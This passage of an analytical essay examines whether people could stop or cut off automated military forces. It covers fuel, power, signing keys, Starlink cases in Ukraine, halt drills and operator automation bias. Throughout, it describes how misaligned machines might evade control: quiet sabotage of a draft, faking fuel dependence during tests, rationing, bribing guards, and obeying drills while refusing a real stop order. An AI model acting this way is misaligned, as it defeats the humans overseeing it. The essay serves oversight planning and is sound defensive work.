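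History offers little reassurance that a faction could rebuild a human force while its automated forces opposed it. Schubert attributes the American achievement in the Second World War partly to the country's insular position and its allies' resistance. No enemy was bombing the training camps or arresting the instructors. Automated forces that opposed a rebuilding would already be inside the country, and they would probably learn of it early because a draft is hard to hide. The American plan, for example, begins with a public vote in Congress and a lottery on live television.

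The instructors would be the obvious target. If the machines captured all 2,000 trained people in the growth model, the force could not grow, however many people volunteered. The machines might not need violence, because software that manages the draft could send notices to old addresses, fail healthy recruits at the medical check or lose orders for boots and ammunition. Each of these would look like ordinary incompetence, and a faction might take months to suspect sabotage.

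A faction facing an unwilling automated force could probably rebuild a human one only after a cut-off had stopped or at least isolated the machines, or in a place they could not reach, such as an ally's territory. In both cases, rebuilding would start later than the faction is likely to have planned. With a cut-off, it would start only when the machines ran out of fuel, and the faction's own training camps may also lack the power or communications it withdrew.

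Rebuilding in quiet times looks safer, since machines that are still obeying orders would have to reveal themselves to resist. But a misaligned system would have a clear reason to act before the new human force was ready, much as De Bruin found that coup attempts rose after rulers created new rival forces. The growth model suggests that the human force is weakest in its first months, when half of its experienced people are in classrooms.

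This favours keeping a core over planning to recreate one. Dewar and colleagues assume that forces an army could make ready later cost far less than forces that are ready now. Keeping 2,000 instructors who run small courses every year would cost a small fraction of what 72,000 soldiers do. The yearly courses would also give the machines no particular moment to act.

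## Which infrastructure gives humans a hold over automated forces?

A faction too weak to defeat its machines, and with no time to rebuild a human force, can still try cutting off an input the machines need. People have a *hold* over automated forces if physically withholding an input would stop the machines within the override window.

### What the machines need

The endurance figures in this table are rough estimates from how such equipment usually works. A faction would have to measure its own.

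| Input | People who can withhold it | How long the machines might last | What would end the hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data link | Satellite operators, crews at masts and cable stations | Seconds if people pilot the machines, no limit if they are autonomous | On-board autonomy, other networks |
| Outside computing | Data-centre staff and guards | Minutes after shutdown | On-board chips, copies in other data centres |
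| Grid electricity | Power-station and substation crews | Hours on batteries, days on generators | Solar panels, large fuel stocks |
| Vehicle fuel | Depot crews, tanker drivers | Days to weeks | Stockpiles, robot tankers |
| Munitions | Armourers, depot crews, factory workers | Days of heavy fighting, years of quiet policing | Stockpiles, automated depots |
| Repairs and spare parts | Mechanics, parts makers | Weeks to years, with a gradual decline | Robot mechanics |
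| Software updates | Developers | Months to years | AI that writes its own updates |
| Signed permission to operate | Holders of the signing keys | Until the permission expires | Permission that never expires, stolen keys |
| New chips | Chip factories, exporting countries | Years | Stockpiles, automated chip factories |

Most items in the last column also have good military uses. Stockpiles help an army survive a siege, and on-board computing keeps a drone working when an enemy jams its radio. But they also make it harder for the faction to cut off its own machines, so a faction that prepares for a capable foreign enemy may unintentionally lose its hold over them.

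Signing keys could provide the most precise cut-off, because they can stop machines without cutting power to hospitals. A *signing key* is a secret code used to prove to a machine that software or an order is genuine. If a machine needs a newly signed permission every week, the people who hold the key can stop it within a week by refusing to sign, but a machine that checks signatures only when it installs an update will keep running its old software. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a similar expiring licence for AI chips in 2024, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

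The machine itself checks the permission, so an AI system that could alter the check could ignore it. Building the check into the chip would make this harder, but the technology is immature. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates the readiness of many ways to stop AI work and places controls built into chips in its lowest category, for ideas without a working prototype. The think tank is more optimistic, saying that versions already exist but need hardening against sophisticated attacks. Armies may also dislike permissions that expire quickly, since an enemy who killed the people holding the keys could disarm the country within a week.

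Barnett and colleagues gave their highest rating to physical measures, such as inspecting data centres, restricting chips at the level of the whole building, and shutting down chip factories. They were writing about governments that want to halt AI development, but a faction could use the same controls on the data centres that run its forces.

### Comparing endurance with the override window

In the earlier example, the ruler with 5,000 people and 95,000 machines had a 20-day window, and needed three days to notice the trouble and decide what to do. Here are five possible cut-offs, with invented figures:

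| Input | Time to close it off | Endurance | Total, including the first 3 days | Within 20 days? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity for the machines' bases | 1 day | 4 days | 8 days | Yes |
| Signed permission, renewed weekly | None | Up to 7 days | Up to 10 days | Yes |
| Vehicle fuel | 1 day | 10 days | 14 days | Yes |
| Ammunition | 1 day | 60 days | 64 days | No |
| New chips | 1 day | Years | Years | No |

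The force stops when it runs out of any one input it can't do without, so the faction needs only one complete hold. A partial hold is worth much less. For anything the machines can store,

endurance = stock ÷ (daily use − daily resupply)

Machines with ten days of fuel last 20 days if they control depots that replace half of what they use, and 100 days if those depots replace 90%.

The machines could also ration fuel. If two-thirds of them parked, the same ten-day stock would keep the other third, about 32,000 machines, running for 30 days. That is longer than the window, and 32,000 machines could still be too many for 5,000 people to fight. Endurance estimates based on ordinary fuel records are therefore probably too low for a resisting force.

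A faction could test endurance by stopping fuel deliveries to 500 machines and counting how many still work each day. But a misaligned force could make itself look more dependent on deliveries than it is by burning fuel faster during the test. An inspector should also measure the tanks and work out how long the fuel would last at the lowest consumption the engines allow.

Without repairs, an automated force shrinks gradually. If machines break down at random, the share still working after t days is e^(−t/T), where T is the average time between breakdowns. Suppose the mechanics walk out on the third day, which leaves 17 days of the window. At the end, only 9% of the machines still work if each breaks down about once a week, compared with 75% if each breaks down every two months and 98% if each breaks down every two years. More reliable machines could therefore end the mechanics' hold before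 robots can repair each other.

New chips matter even less in a crisis. If 5% of the machines' chips fail each year, a complete embargo would disable about 270 of the 95,000 machines in 20 days and would take about 13 years to disable half. An embargo is better suited to preventing growth. Barnett and colleagues consider a worldwide moratorium on new AI chips feasible because only a few dozen advanced factories make these chips. They cite forecasts that the world's AI computing power would grow a hundredfold by 2030. A moratorium would stop much of that growth, but existing chips would keep running. Most factions also have no chip factories, so foreign governments have this hold instead.

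### Starlink in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine offers unusually good evidence about cutting data links, because both armies have lost satellite service from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. SpaceX runs the satellite internet service Starlink and provides a military version, Starshield, mainly under Pentagon contracts.

In September 2022, while Ukraine was trying to retake the Kherson region, Musk told a senior engineer to cut Starlink coverage there, according to three people who spoke to Reuters, as reported in Deccan Herald's *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service* (2025). According to Brovko's *Elon Musk ordered Starlink to be turned off*, engineers deactivated at least a hundred terminals, which disrupted drones, artillery and a plan to encircle Russian troops. Ukraine still retook the city of Kherson that November.

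On 5 February 2026, SpaceX cut off Starlink terminals that were not on Ukraine's list of approved terminals, including those Russian troops had been using without permission. For several days Russian units relied mainly on older equipment, according to OSW's *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war* (2026). By 9 February, a Ukrainian defence adviser was reporting mass deliveries of terminals for Russia's own satellites, while Russian drone units made more use of *mesh networks*, in which radios relay each other's signals.

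The effect on the fighting is less clear. Ukraine retook 201 square kilometres between 11 and 15 February, its fastest gain since 2023, according to an Agence France-Presse analysis (BSS, *Ukraine made fastest battlefield gain in 2.5 years last week*, 2026). But Russia had controlled only 72 of them and had only claimed the other 129. Some Ukrainian soldiers told Gwara Media that the reported advances were exaggerated or old. The Russian government had also restricted Telegram, a messaging service its troops relied on (Stuart, *Ukraine reclaims more than 200km of territory*, 2026). Russian bloggers complained that messages between units and command posts now took hours instead of minutes. Over the month as a whole, Russia was still gaining ground.

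Early in 2026, SpaceX introduced speed limits to stop Russian attack drones from using its Starlink terminals, but exempted Ukrainian military accounts. On the night of 14 October, those accounts began to lose their connections too. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reports that links failed at speeds between 72 and 161 km/h, and that the threshold rose to 160 km/h the next day. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) instead reports that the threshold started at 160 km/h, fell to 60–80 km/h and then rose again. Ukrainian drone units had to find the limit by trial and error.

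On the first day, recorded hits on Russian equipment fell to 71% below the previous month's average, according to figures in *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026) from a group that analyses public footage. One commander said his unit lost more than $1 million worth of drones in the first night. A single day's count is weak evidence, and some hits may have gone unrecorded because the video travels over the same link. Still, such a large fall suggests that many of these drones could not work properly without the connection.

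Full service returned on 24 October, when Ukraine's defence minister reported stable links above 400 km/h, according to ABC News' *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted* (2026). President Zelensky said on 12 November that the limits were back. A Ukrainian representative cited in Vedomosti's *Представитель Украины заявил о сохранении ограничений на работу Starshield* (2026) said they were still in force on 25 November.

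It is still unclear who ordered the limits. Sources told Reuters that the order came from the White House. President Trump said he had not given it, his secretaries of state and defence denied the administration was involved, and Musk said Starshield was under the US government's control. In November, according to Zelensky, SpaceX denied there were any restrictions and blamed a technical problem. A faction that rents its satellite link may likewise find that someone else can stop its machines, and that it can't make that person do so when it needs to. An inspector should therefore ask who owns the satellites and whose order the operator would obey.

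### Machines that can do without the link

Cutting a data link can stop machines sooner than cutting any other input, but the effect lasts only until the other side finds a substitute. Russia had substitutes on the way within four days. Cutting off fuel has a similar weakness, because machines with ten days of fuel never stop if they can arrange another supply in eight.

Every interruption also encourages an army to make its drones less dependent on the link. A Ukrainian drone unit told Militarnyi that some of its systems did not need Starlink and that "we all knew that sooner or later this day would come." Kuragina thinks the most realistic alternative is a mix of communication channels and more autonomous drones, because an independent satellite network would take years to build. If Ukraine makes these changes, the same restriction will have much less effect next time.

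Cutting the link to machines that can finish a mission alone may make matters worse, because the faction can then no longer order them to stop. Some models land when they lose their connection, some fly home, and some carry on, so a faction should know in advance what each model does. Testers can find out by switching off the transmitter at a firing range, with nothing to indicate to the machine's software that a test is under way. The share of the force that stops when the link is lost is a useful indicator, and it needs to be measured again after every software update.

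### Restoring a grid by hand

People can also undo a hostile cut-off if they still know how to operate the infrastructure. On 23 December 2015, hackers took control of computers at three Ukrainian electricity companies and opened the circuit breakers at about 30 substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. The hackers also disabled devices that the control rooms needed to close the breakers remotely. Staff drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand, and restored power within about six hours. The companies ran parts of their networks manually for months afterwards.

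They could do this because they had enough trained people, working vehicles, and breakers with manual controls. A faction can count all three, and it can also measure how long its crews take to reach every substation and operate it without the control room.

The hackers were far away, so nobody stopped the crews at the gate, but robots guarding the substations could have. Holding a site also takes more people than visiting one. It takes about 4.2 people to staff one post around the clock, so a ruler with 200 people could keep a single guard at only 47 substations.

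GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* examines an attack that would cut power to about 100 million people for roughly a week, around ten thousand times as disruptive as any cyberattack on a grid so far. It concludes that the attackers' main obstacle is coordinating many different skills against dozens to hundreds of targets. Automated forces that already guard the grid might find this easier, since they would start out at many of the targets.

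### The price of pulling the plug

A faction may be able to cut power to its automated forces but not dare to, because the blackout would also hit civilians. GovAI estimates that a week-long blackout in an American scenario would cause $100 billion in damage, or about $143 per person per day. At that rate, a ten-day blackout in a country of 30 million would cost about $43 billion. If the machines' bases had separate power lines, so that only a million people nearby lost electricity, the cost would fall to about $1.4 billion. These comparisons are rough, because the rate may not apply to other countries and the damage per day probably rises as a blackout continues. But observers can easily check whether a base shares a power line with a city.

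Civilians may also run out of power before the machines do. If hospitals have two days of generator fuel and the machines' bases have four, the hospitals will lose power two days earlier. Armies tend to be better prepared for blackouts than cities. On 7 February 2026, a Russian attack forced emergency power cuts in most regions of Ukraine, according to OSW, yet Ukrainian troops launched their own attack over the next two days. The ruler should therefore compare how long the machines and the population can each last without grid power.

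Even a cut-off aimed only at drones can harm civilians. Cook (2026) reports in *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* that Ukraine's interceptor drones lose their satellite connection above 160 km/h, which is too slow to catch Russia's jet-powered attack drones. Zelensky said this limit was helping Russian drones hit electrical substations, which contributed to power cuts.

In their October 2026 failure-mode analysis, Sienicki and Sienicki list human dependence among the reasons why a simple off switch may not be enough. They also say that handing authority to AI need not permanently disempower people who still have ways to replace it. A faction can test whether it has such replacements. It could record how many hospitals ran on their generators for four days in the past year, how many waterworks the staff can operate by hand, and how many towns human police can patrol without machines.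 It should exclude generators that nobody has started for five years.

In extreme cases, the damage from a shutdown could rival the danger it is meant to stop. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, examines three emergency responses to a hostile AI that has spread around the world: setting off nuclear weapons at high altitude so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics below, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialised AI to fight the hostile one. None would be reliable, and all could cause catastrophic collateral damage, according to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025). A rogue AI could copy itself across many servers, Vox explains, so stopping it might mean disabling large parts of the internet.

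The faction may be able to stop its robots even if it can't eliminate the AI that commands them, because robots are physical objects in known places and they all need energy. A copy of the command software in a foreign data centre can't refuel a truck or direct a robot it can't reach. But the robots would have to stay disconnected, or the surviving copies could take command again when the power came back.

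### When the machines need nothing from people

In the endurance formula, a force that is resupplied as fast as it uses its supplies never runs out. If that were true of every input, no cut-off would work. Cotra calls the limiting case a "self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems with enough chips, power stations, factories and robots to keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human died. Being able to run this infrastructure would not be enough, because if people still ran the power stations, the AI systems might not be able to take over in time after the people had gone.

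Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. In a conversation with her, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gave a median estimate of about fifty years, with a below 10% chance that it happens within 20 years and a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

Much of Lee and Cotra's disagreement is about robots' bodies. Lee argues that human hands are far better than robotic ones at delicate work, and that a human body can work for decades, while a robot may need to return to the factory after a week with a worn-out elbow motor. Even with a good prototype, he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to build the hundreds of millions of affordable, repairable robots needed. He points to a small delivery robot that seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier and still hadn't. Cotra thinks robots are held back mainly by a lack of intelligence, as she believes self-driving cars were.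 If so, better AI could quickly make existing designs useful, and factories could then increase production each year as they have for solar panels and batteries.

They also disagree about the last few tasks left to people. Lee expects companies to automate 95% to 99% of a job with specialised machines and pay a person to do the rest, because that is cheaper than building a robot that can do everything. People would still do these tasks in mines, in forests and on telephone poles around the world. He also says that chip factories depend on knowledge that workers have never written down, and that restarting the industry without those workers could take decades. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because chip production is so profitable, and that very capable systems could relearn the rest from textbooks and trial and error. She also takes seriously the possibility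 that AI far more intelligent than people would invent tiny self-replicating machines and not need humanoid robots.

Lee and Cotra would both watch the number of humanoid robots and what they can do. Lee would pay particular attention to their cost and how easily people can repair them. He would expect self-sufficiency sooner if their numbers grew rapidly. If robotics advanced quickly but companies built few humanoids, he would take it as a sign that people were still essential. Cotra would track the quality of robotic hands, progress in general-purpose robotics, and the automation of chip factories and power production. If general-purpose robotics stagnated, she would expect the robot route to take longer. Above all, she wants a detailed count of the people needed to keep AI systems running, which she guesses is now in the tens of millions.

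A faction could lose its hold well before either forecast comes true, because its machines need only outlast the override window, not mine quartz or build chip factories. In the earlier example, robots that seldom break down and have three weeks of stored fuel would keep running through the window despite a cut-off of fuel or repairs, even if Lee is right that full self-sufficiency is fifty years away. The people in his scattered jobs would also be of limited help, since a miners' strike in Chile would take months or years to affect a robot on patrol.

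Cotra says that once AI systems need only hundreds or thousands of people, a small number who are coerced or willing to help could be enough for a takeover. A faction could lose its last hold over its automated forces in the same way. If that hold is a single fuel depot with twelve guards on duty, the machines could bribe the guards and might not have to capture the depot or do without fuel.

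## Would an order to stop be given in time and obeyed?

Even guards who can't be bribed will leave a fuel depot open if nobody orders them to close it. A faction can get some idea of whether its people would notice trouble in time by recording how often operators reject the machines' recommendations and how long they spend on each one. It can also give the force an unannounced order to halt and measure how long it takes to stop.

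### Operators who could have said no

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a cascade of human and machine failures, in which the Patriot's automated tracking and identification systems made errors and units habitually left the automated settings on. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the crew that fired on the Tornado had about one minute to decide. The crew had the authority to hold fire, but little chance in that time to find out that the display was wrong.

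Rejecting a machine's output can be just as deadly as accepting it. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew overruled the system under extreme stress. A faction therefore can't treat a high rejection rate as a sign of good supervision.

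The best-known claim about review times comes from the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli magazine *+972* that the army was using a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants for bombing. An anonymous intelligence officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that it was a man. Abraham's sources also said the system was known to be wrong in about 10% of cases. At that pace, one officer could approve about 180 targets an hour, of which 18 would be mistakes.

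The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its analysts had to examine every target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. They attribute the results to the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. A log of how long each review took would help settle this, but none is public.

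Review time can shrink without anyone deciding that it should. Kahn and colleagues cite a US Army corps in which 20 people using the Maven targeting system performed about as well as a cell of more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. If those 20 people handle the same number of targets, each is responsible for 100 times as many. The number of decisions per reviewer is easy to track and would show such a change early.

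An average review time is harder to interpret, since an operator can stare at a screen for two minutes without paying attention. Comparing review times for easy and difficult cases helps. Operators who spend 20 seconds on a clear photograph and three minutes on a blurred one are probably looking at both, but operators who spend 20 seconds on every photograph may just be clicking through them.

### What a low rejection rate can hide

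Suppose that operators reject 2% of a machine's recommendations, and that they never reject a correct one. Then

rejection rate = machine's error rate × share of errors the operators catch

Very different situations produce the same 2%:

| Machine's error rate | Share of errors caught | Rejection rate | Errors that get through, per 1,000 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 2% | 0 |
| 4% | 50% | 2% | 20 |
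| 10% | 20% | 2% | 80 |
| 40% | 5% | 2% | 380 |

Planting known errors among the real recommendations can distinguish these situations. If the operators catch 10 out of 50, their catch rate is about 20%, and the machine is probably wrong about 10% of the time. With only 50 planted errors, the catch rate could plausibly be from 11% to 33%, but even that range rules out the first two rows of the table. Airports already use this method, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and then shows screeners whether they spotted them.

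The test can overstate how well operators catch errors if the planted errors are too frequent. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. If testers make every tenth recommendation false, the operators will be more alert than usual. If they plant one error in every 200 recommendations, they need 10,000 recommendations to plant 50 errors.

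Planted errors also have to look like the mistakes the machine would make. A target with no photograph is easy to reject, but a misaligned machine would choose falsehoods that people tend to believe and attach convincing evidence, so the measured catch rate is closer to an upper limit on how often operators would catch deliberate deception. Testers should keep the list of planted errors away from the machine, which could otherwise flag them for the operators. They also need a reliable block that prevents anyone from firing at a false target.

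### Who trusts the machine too much

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. Horowitz and Kahn studied it in a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Someone who switches from a right answer to the algorithm's wrong one has trusted it too much, and someone who keeps a wrong answer despite its correct advice has trusted it too little.

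People with the least experience of AI were slightly too distrustful. Those with a little experience relied on the algorithm too much, and this tendency levelled off among the most experienced. If the same is true of soldiers, a short course on AI could make an operator worse at supervising it.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The researchers think military training and classes on AI may be the reason, but they can't prove it. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, for a small amount of course credit, and most finished in about 12 minutes. They did so without the exhaustion or pressure from commanders that operators could face in war. A faction could use planted errors to find out whether training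 helps its own operators under more realistic conditions.

Reliable machines can make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors when automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. If a ruler's machines performed excellently for years, their supervisors would thus become less attentive.

People can also fail to act because the automated system raised no alarm, which researchers call an *error of omission*. For an override, this may matter more than wrongly approved targets, because misaligned machines are unlikely to raise an alarm about themselves. Testers could measure it by having a few patrol robots leave their assigned area while the warning system stays silent. The number of hours until somebody reports them would directly measure the time to notice.

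### Timing a halt

A halt test should start when evidence of trouble arrives, not when the order to stop is given. Suppose a duty officer receives such evidence at 2 a.m. and takes six hours to find someone with the authority to stop the force, and the machines then halt within 40 seconds of the order. A reported halting time of 40 seconds would be accurate but would omit nearly all of the delay.

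The machines that stop last, or never stop, matter more than the average. If each machine has a 99% chance of receiving the order, a 99% chance of accepting it as genuine and a 99% chance of carrying it out, about 97% will stop, leaving about 2,800 of a force of 95,000 still running. The ruler's 5,000 people might cope with these machines if the machines are spread across the country, but probably not if they all belong to the unit that guards the command centre. The test should therefore record which machines kept going and where they were.

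### What American rules require

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior" and clear procedures for operators to switch functions off. An autonomous weapon that can't complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break it off or prompt the operator for further input.

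Many autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before they enter service, although the deputy secretary can waive this for urgent military need. The officials must verify that testers assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and showed that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. If the software later changes, testers must check that critical safety features still work.

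These rules require much more than an off switch written into a contract. But the directive sets no maximum time for a halt and no minimum success rate, and it doesn't require unannounced stop drills once a weapon is in service. It also excludes unarmed platforms, cyber tools and anything else that is not a weapon system. It may therefore not cover software that plans the movements of a thousand armed drones, though it clearly covers the drones themselves. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* finds it unclear where AI agents that plan and carry out military actions would fit.

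The rules may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and requires it to review the text every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, and no revised version appears to be public. The memorandum calls for "controllable" AI, meaning that people can monitor it and take corrective action. It also requires agencies to ensure that no company or enemy can disable an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would protect American forces from interruptions like the one Ukraine suffered with Starlink, but fewer outsiders would be able to stop the machines.

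The Senate Armed Services Committee approved more detailed language on 10 June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee's draft would require ways to intervene or terminate, fail-safes that allow manual control, and a central record of failures and near misses. It relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office to check that the weapons work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds in the same year's budget request.

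Official statements can make human control sound stricter than the rules require. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive doesn't require this, and CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had already corrected the same misunderstanding about the 2012 version. According to Just Security, some weapons can now find and attack targets alone, and only policy keeps a person involved. Anduril's Altius drone, for example, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself but waits for an operator to approve the attack. A faction could remove the need for approval by changing its policy and perhaps some settings.

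If a stop function has worked only once, on one drone at a firing range with a clear radio signal, that is weak evidence that thousands of drones would stop at the same moment over a jammed network. Outsiders can rarely tell how much testing a particular weapon has had. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson would not discuss the review of any specific system.

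### A game about shutting machines down

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND game, Robot Insurgency, that explored how American officials might respond if they had to stop a large number of machines. RAND ran the game four times, each with a different group of ten to sixteen players. They took the roles of the president's top national security officials and had two hours and no preparation. In the first turn, they learned of a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. No one knew who had done it. In the second turn, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had begun taking over factories around the world.

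All four groups wanted to shut down the machines at risk but doubted that the government could do it on a large scale. Players wanted a plan to identify, track and shut down compromised systems, and indicated that the United States had neither such a plan nor the means to carry it out. The government would need help from the companies that make and run the machines, some of them abroad. Some players thought the shutdown switches would have to be physically built into the machines, in case the attackers had already compromised the software.

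The players also spent much of their time trying to work out who was to blame. If China had attacked, they wanted to prepare for war with it, but if an AI had gone rogue, they wanted China's help in locking down networks, and they could hardly do both. A ruler whose patrol robots stop responding would have a similar problem, since the cause might be a rival general, a foreign hacker or the machines themselves. The players found some steps that made sense in every case, such as isolating suspect data centres and neutralising dangerous robots. A faction that agreed on such steps in advance could take them before it knew who was responsible, which might save days.

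A game like this is good for finding questions that nobody has prepared for. It can't measure how long real officials would take to decide, because the organisers control when each turn ends, and it can't show whether any machine would obey. Smith and colleagues report that many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible, but this was partly because the script had already spread the AI agents across the world. The players also based their view that there was no plan on their own judgement, not on an audit of secret government plans. Only about a third of the 50 players were current or former government officials, although the fourth group was made up entirely of such officials.

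### What 30 successful drills prove

A faction can learn more about its machines by actually ordering them to stop. Suppose it does this 30 times and the force halts every time. If the force ignores a stop order with probability p, the chance of 30 successes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰. This chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

If the force stops in all 30 tests of a stop order, the faction can be 95% confident only that such orders fail less than about 10% of the time.

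| Successful drills in a row | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

At one drill a month, 30 drills take two and a half years and 300 take 25 years. The machines will not stay the same for that long. If the manufacturer replaces the software every three months, each version goes through only three drills, which on their own can't rule out a failure rate of 63%. Drills with older versions still provide some evidence if the update was small, but it is hard to say how much.

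The 95,000 machines that stopped in each drill share software and a command network. For failures with a common cause, each drill therefore counts as one test rather than 95,000.

### Obeying a drill and obeying a real order

All of these figures are reliable only if drills resemble the real case. A force might obey an order to stop in a drill but refuse a real one, and current AI models sometimes behave differently when they detect signs of a test.

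Suppose a ruler thinks there is an 80% chance that the force is reliable and always stops, a 10% chance that it is faulty and ignores one order in five, and a 10% chance that it is deceptive and would obey every drill but refuse a real order. After 30 successful drills, the chance that it is faulty has fallen to about 0.01%. The chance that it is deceptive has risen slightly, to 11%, because a deceptive force passes the drills as easily as a reliable one. Drills are therefore good at finding dead radios, expired keys and confusion over who may give the order, but repeating them would never expose the deception.

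Removing the signs that a stop order is a test can make the result more informative. The order should arrive at a random time, through the usual channel, while the machines are doing real work, and very few people should know about it in advance. The length of the halt should vary too. Machines that have learned that every halt ends within an hour give up very little by obeying, so their obedience is weak evidence that they would accept a permanent shutdown. But a realistic test that halts all of a country's police robots would leave it with few police. The ruler could halt one district at a time, though the machines might then notice that the rest of the force is still running and conclude that the order is only a drill.

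A duty officer who suspects an emergency is only a drill can order a halt without worrying about the consequences, so the decision will probably take longer in a real emergency.

Drills for cutting off the machines' fuel depend less on their cooperation than tests of a stop order do. If crews reach every fuel depot within a day and close the valves by hand, and someone verifies their reports, the drill shows that they can do it. But machines that let the crews pass in a drill might still block the roads in a real emergency. Each drill also shows the machines which depots matter and how many people the faction can send, so the faction may prefer to rehearse parts of the plan separately, where the machines can't observe them.

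One refusal can be more informative than 30 successes. If a machine receives a genuine order to stop but carries on, and engineers find no ordinary fault, the ruler has strong evidence that recall is unreliable, perhaps while a cut-off is still possible. The ruler should decide before the drill how to respond to a refusal, because after 29 successes everyone will be tempted to dismiss it as a radio fault.

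## Who could observe these things, and how reliably?

A refused stop order is a warning only if the ruler hears about it. The technician who saw the refusal may log it as a radio fault, the technician's commander may not want to pass on bad news, and the software that compiles the weekly summary may leave the refusal out. People outside the faction don't receive the summary, but they may notice things it omits, such as an empty barracks.

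The table gives rough ratings of how well different observers could follow each indicator. "Good" means the observer could probably notice an important change within a few months, "fair" means a partial or late picture, and "poor" means mostly guessing. The leader appears twice because a leader who only reads reports knows much less than one who sends people to look. The ratings are untested judgements.

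| Observer | Human share | Independent command | Reconstitution time | Infrastructure | Drill results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader who relies on reports | Poor | Poor | Poor | Fair | Poor |
| Leader who sends people to check | Good | Fair | Good | Good | Good |
| The faction's officers | Good for their own unit | Fair | Fair | Fair | Fair |
| Domestic opponents | Fair | Poor | Fair | Fair | Poor |
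| Suppliers and cloud providers | Poor | Fair | Poor | Fair | Fair |
| Foreign intelligence | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good | Poor |
| Inspectors with access | Good | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair |
| Journalists using open sources | Fair | Poor | Fair | Fair | Poor |

### Soldiers who exist only on paper

Commanders can be badly wrong about the size of their own forces. In November 2014 Iraq's prime minister, Haider al-Abadi, told parliament that an investigation had found 50,000 soldiers on the payroll who did not exist or did not turn up for duty. Officers had been pocketing all or part of these soldiers' pay. The Islamic State had captured Mosul that June. Reuters later reported that at most 10,000 of the nearly 25,000 soldiers and police who were supposed to be in the city were there.

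Afghanistan had the same problem with "ghost soldiers". In 2015 the US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) warned in audits that officials had little direct oversight of how units recorded attendance, although the United States paid salaries based on those records. The next year, a provincial official in Helmand estimated that about 40% of the forces registered there did not exist. In mid-2019 SIGAR reported that the Afghan forces had about 42,000 fewer members than earlier figures had shown. This was mainly because the American command had stopped relying on Afghan commanders' figures and now counted only people enrolled in a new biometric payroll system.

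The new system did not solve the problem. Khalid Payenda, who resigned as finance minister days before the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, told the BBC that the official total of about 300,000 soldiers and police may have been more than six times too high. By his account, the government asked the chief in each province how many people he had and used the answer to calculate pay and rations. Some commanders kept the bank cards of soldiers who had died or deserted and withdrew their wages. Payenda's figure may be too high, since he had a defeat to explain and the 2019 correction removed only about one name in eight. But a fingerprint in a database cannot show whether an enrolled soldier is still at his post.

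Errors of this size would ruin the plans of the ruler with 5,000 people. If 40% of them did not exist, the remaining 3,000 would have 36% of the expected strength under Lanchester's square law. If the payroll listed six times as many people as existed, the ruler would have about 830 people, enough to guard 16 of the 50 key sites in the earlier plan.

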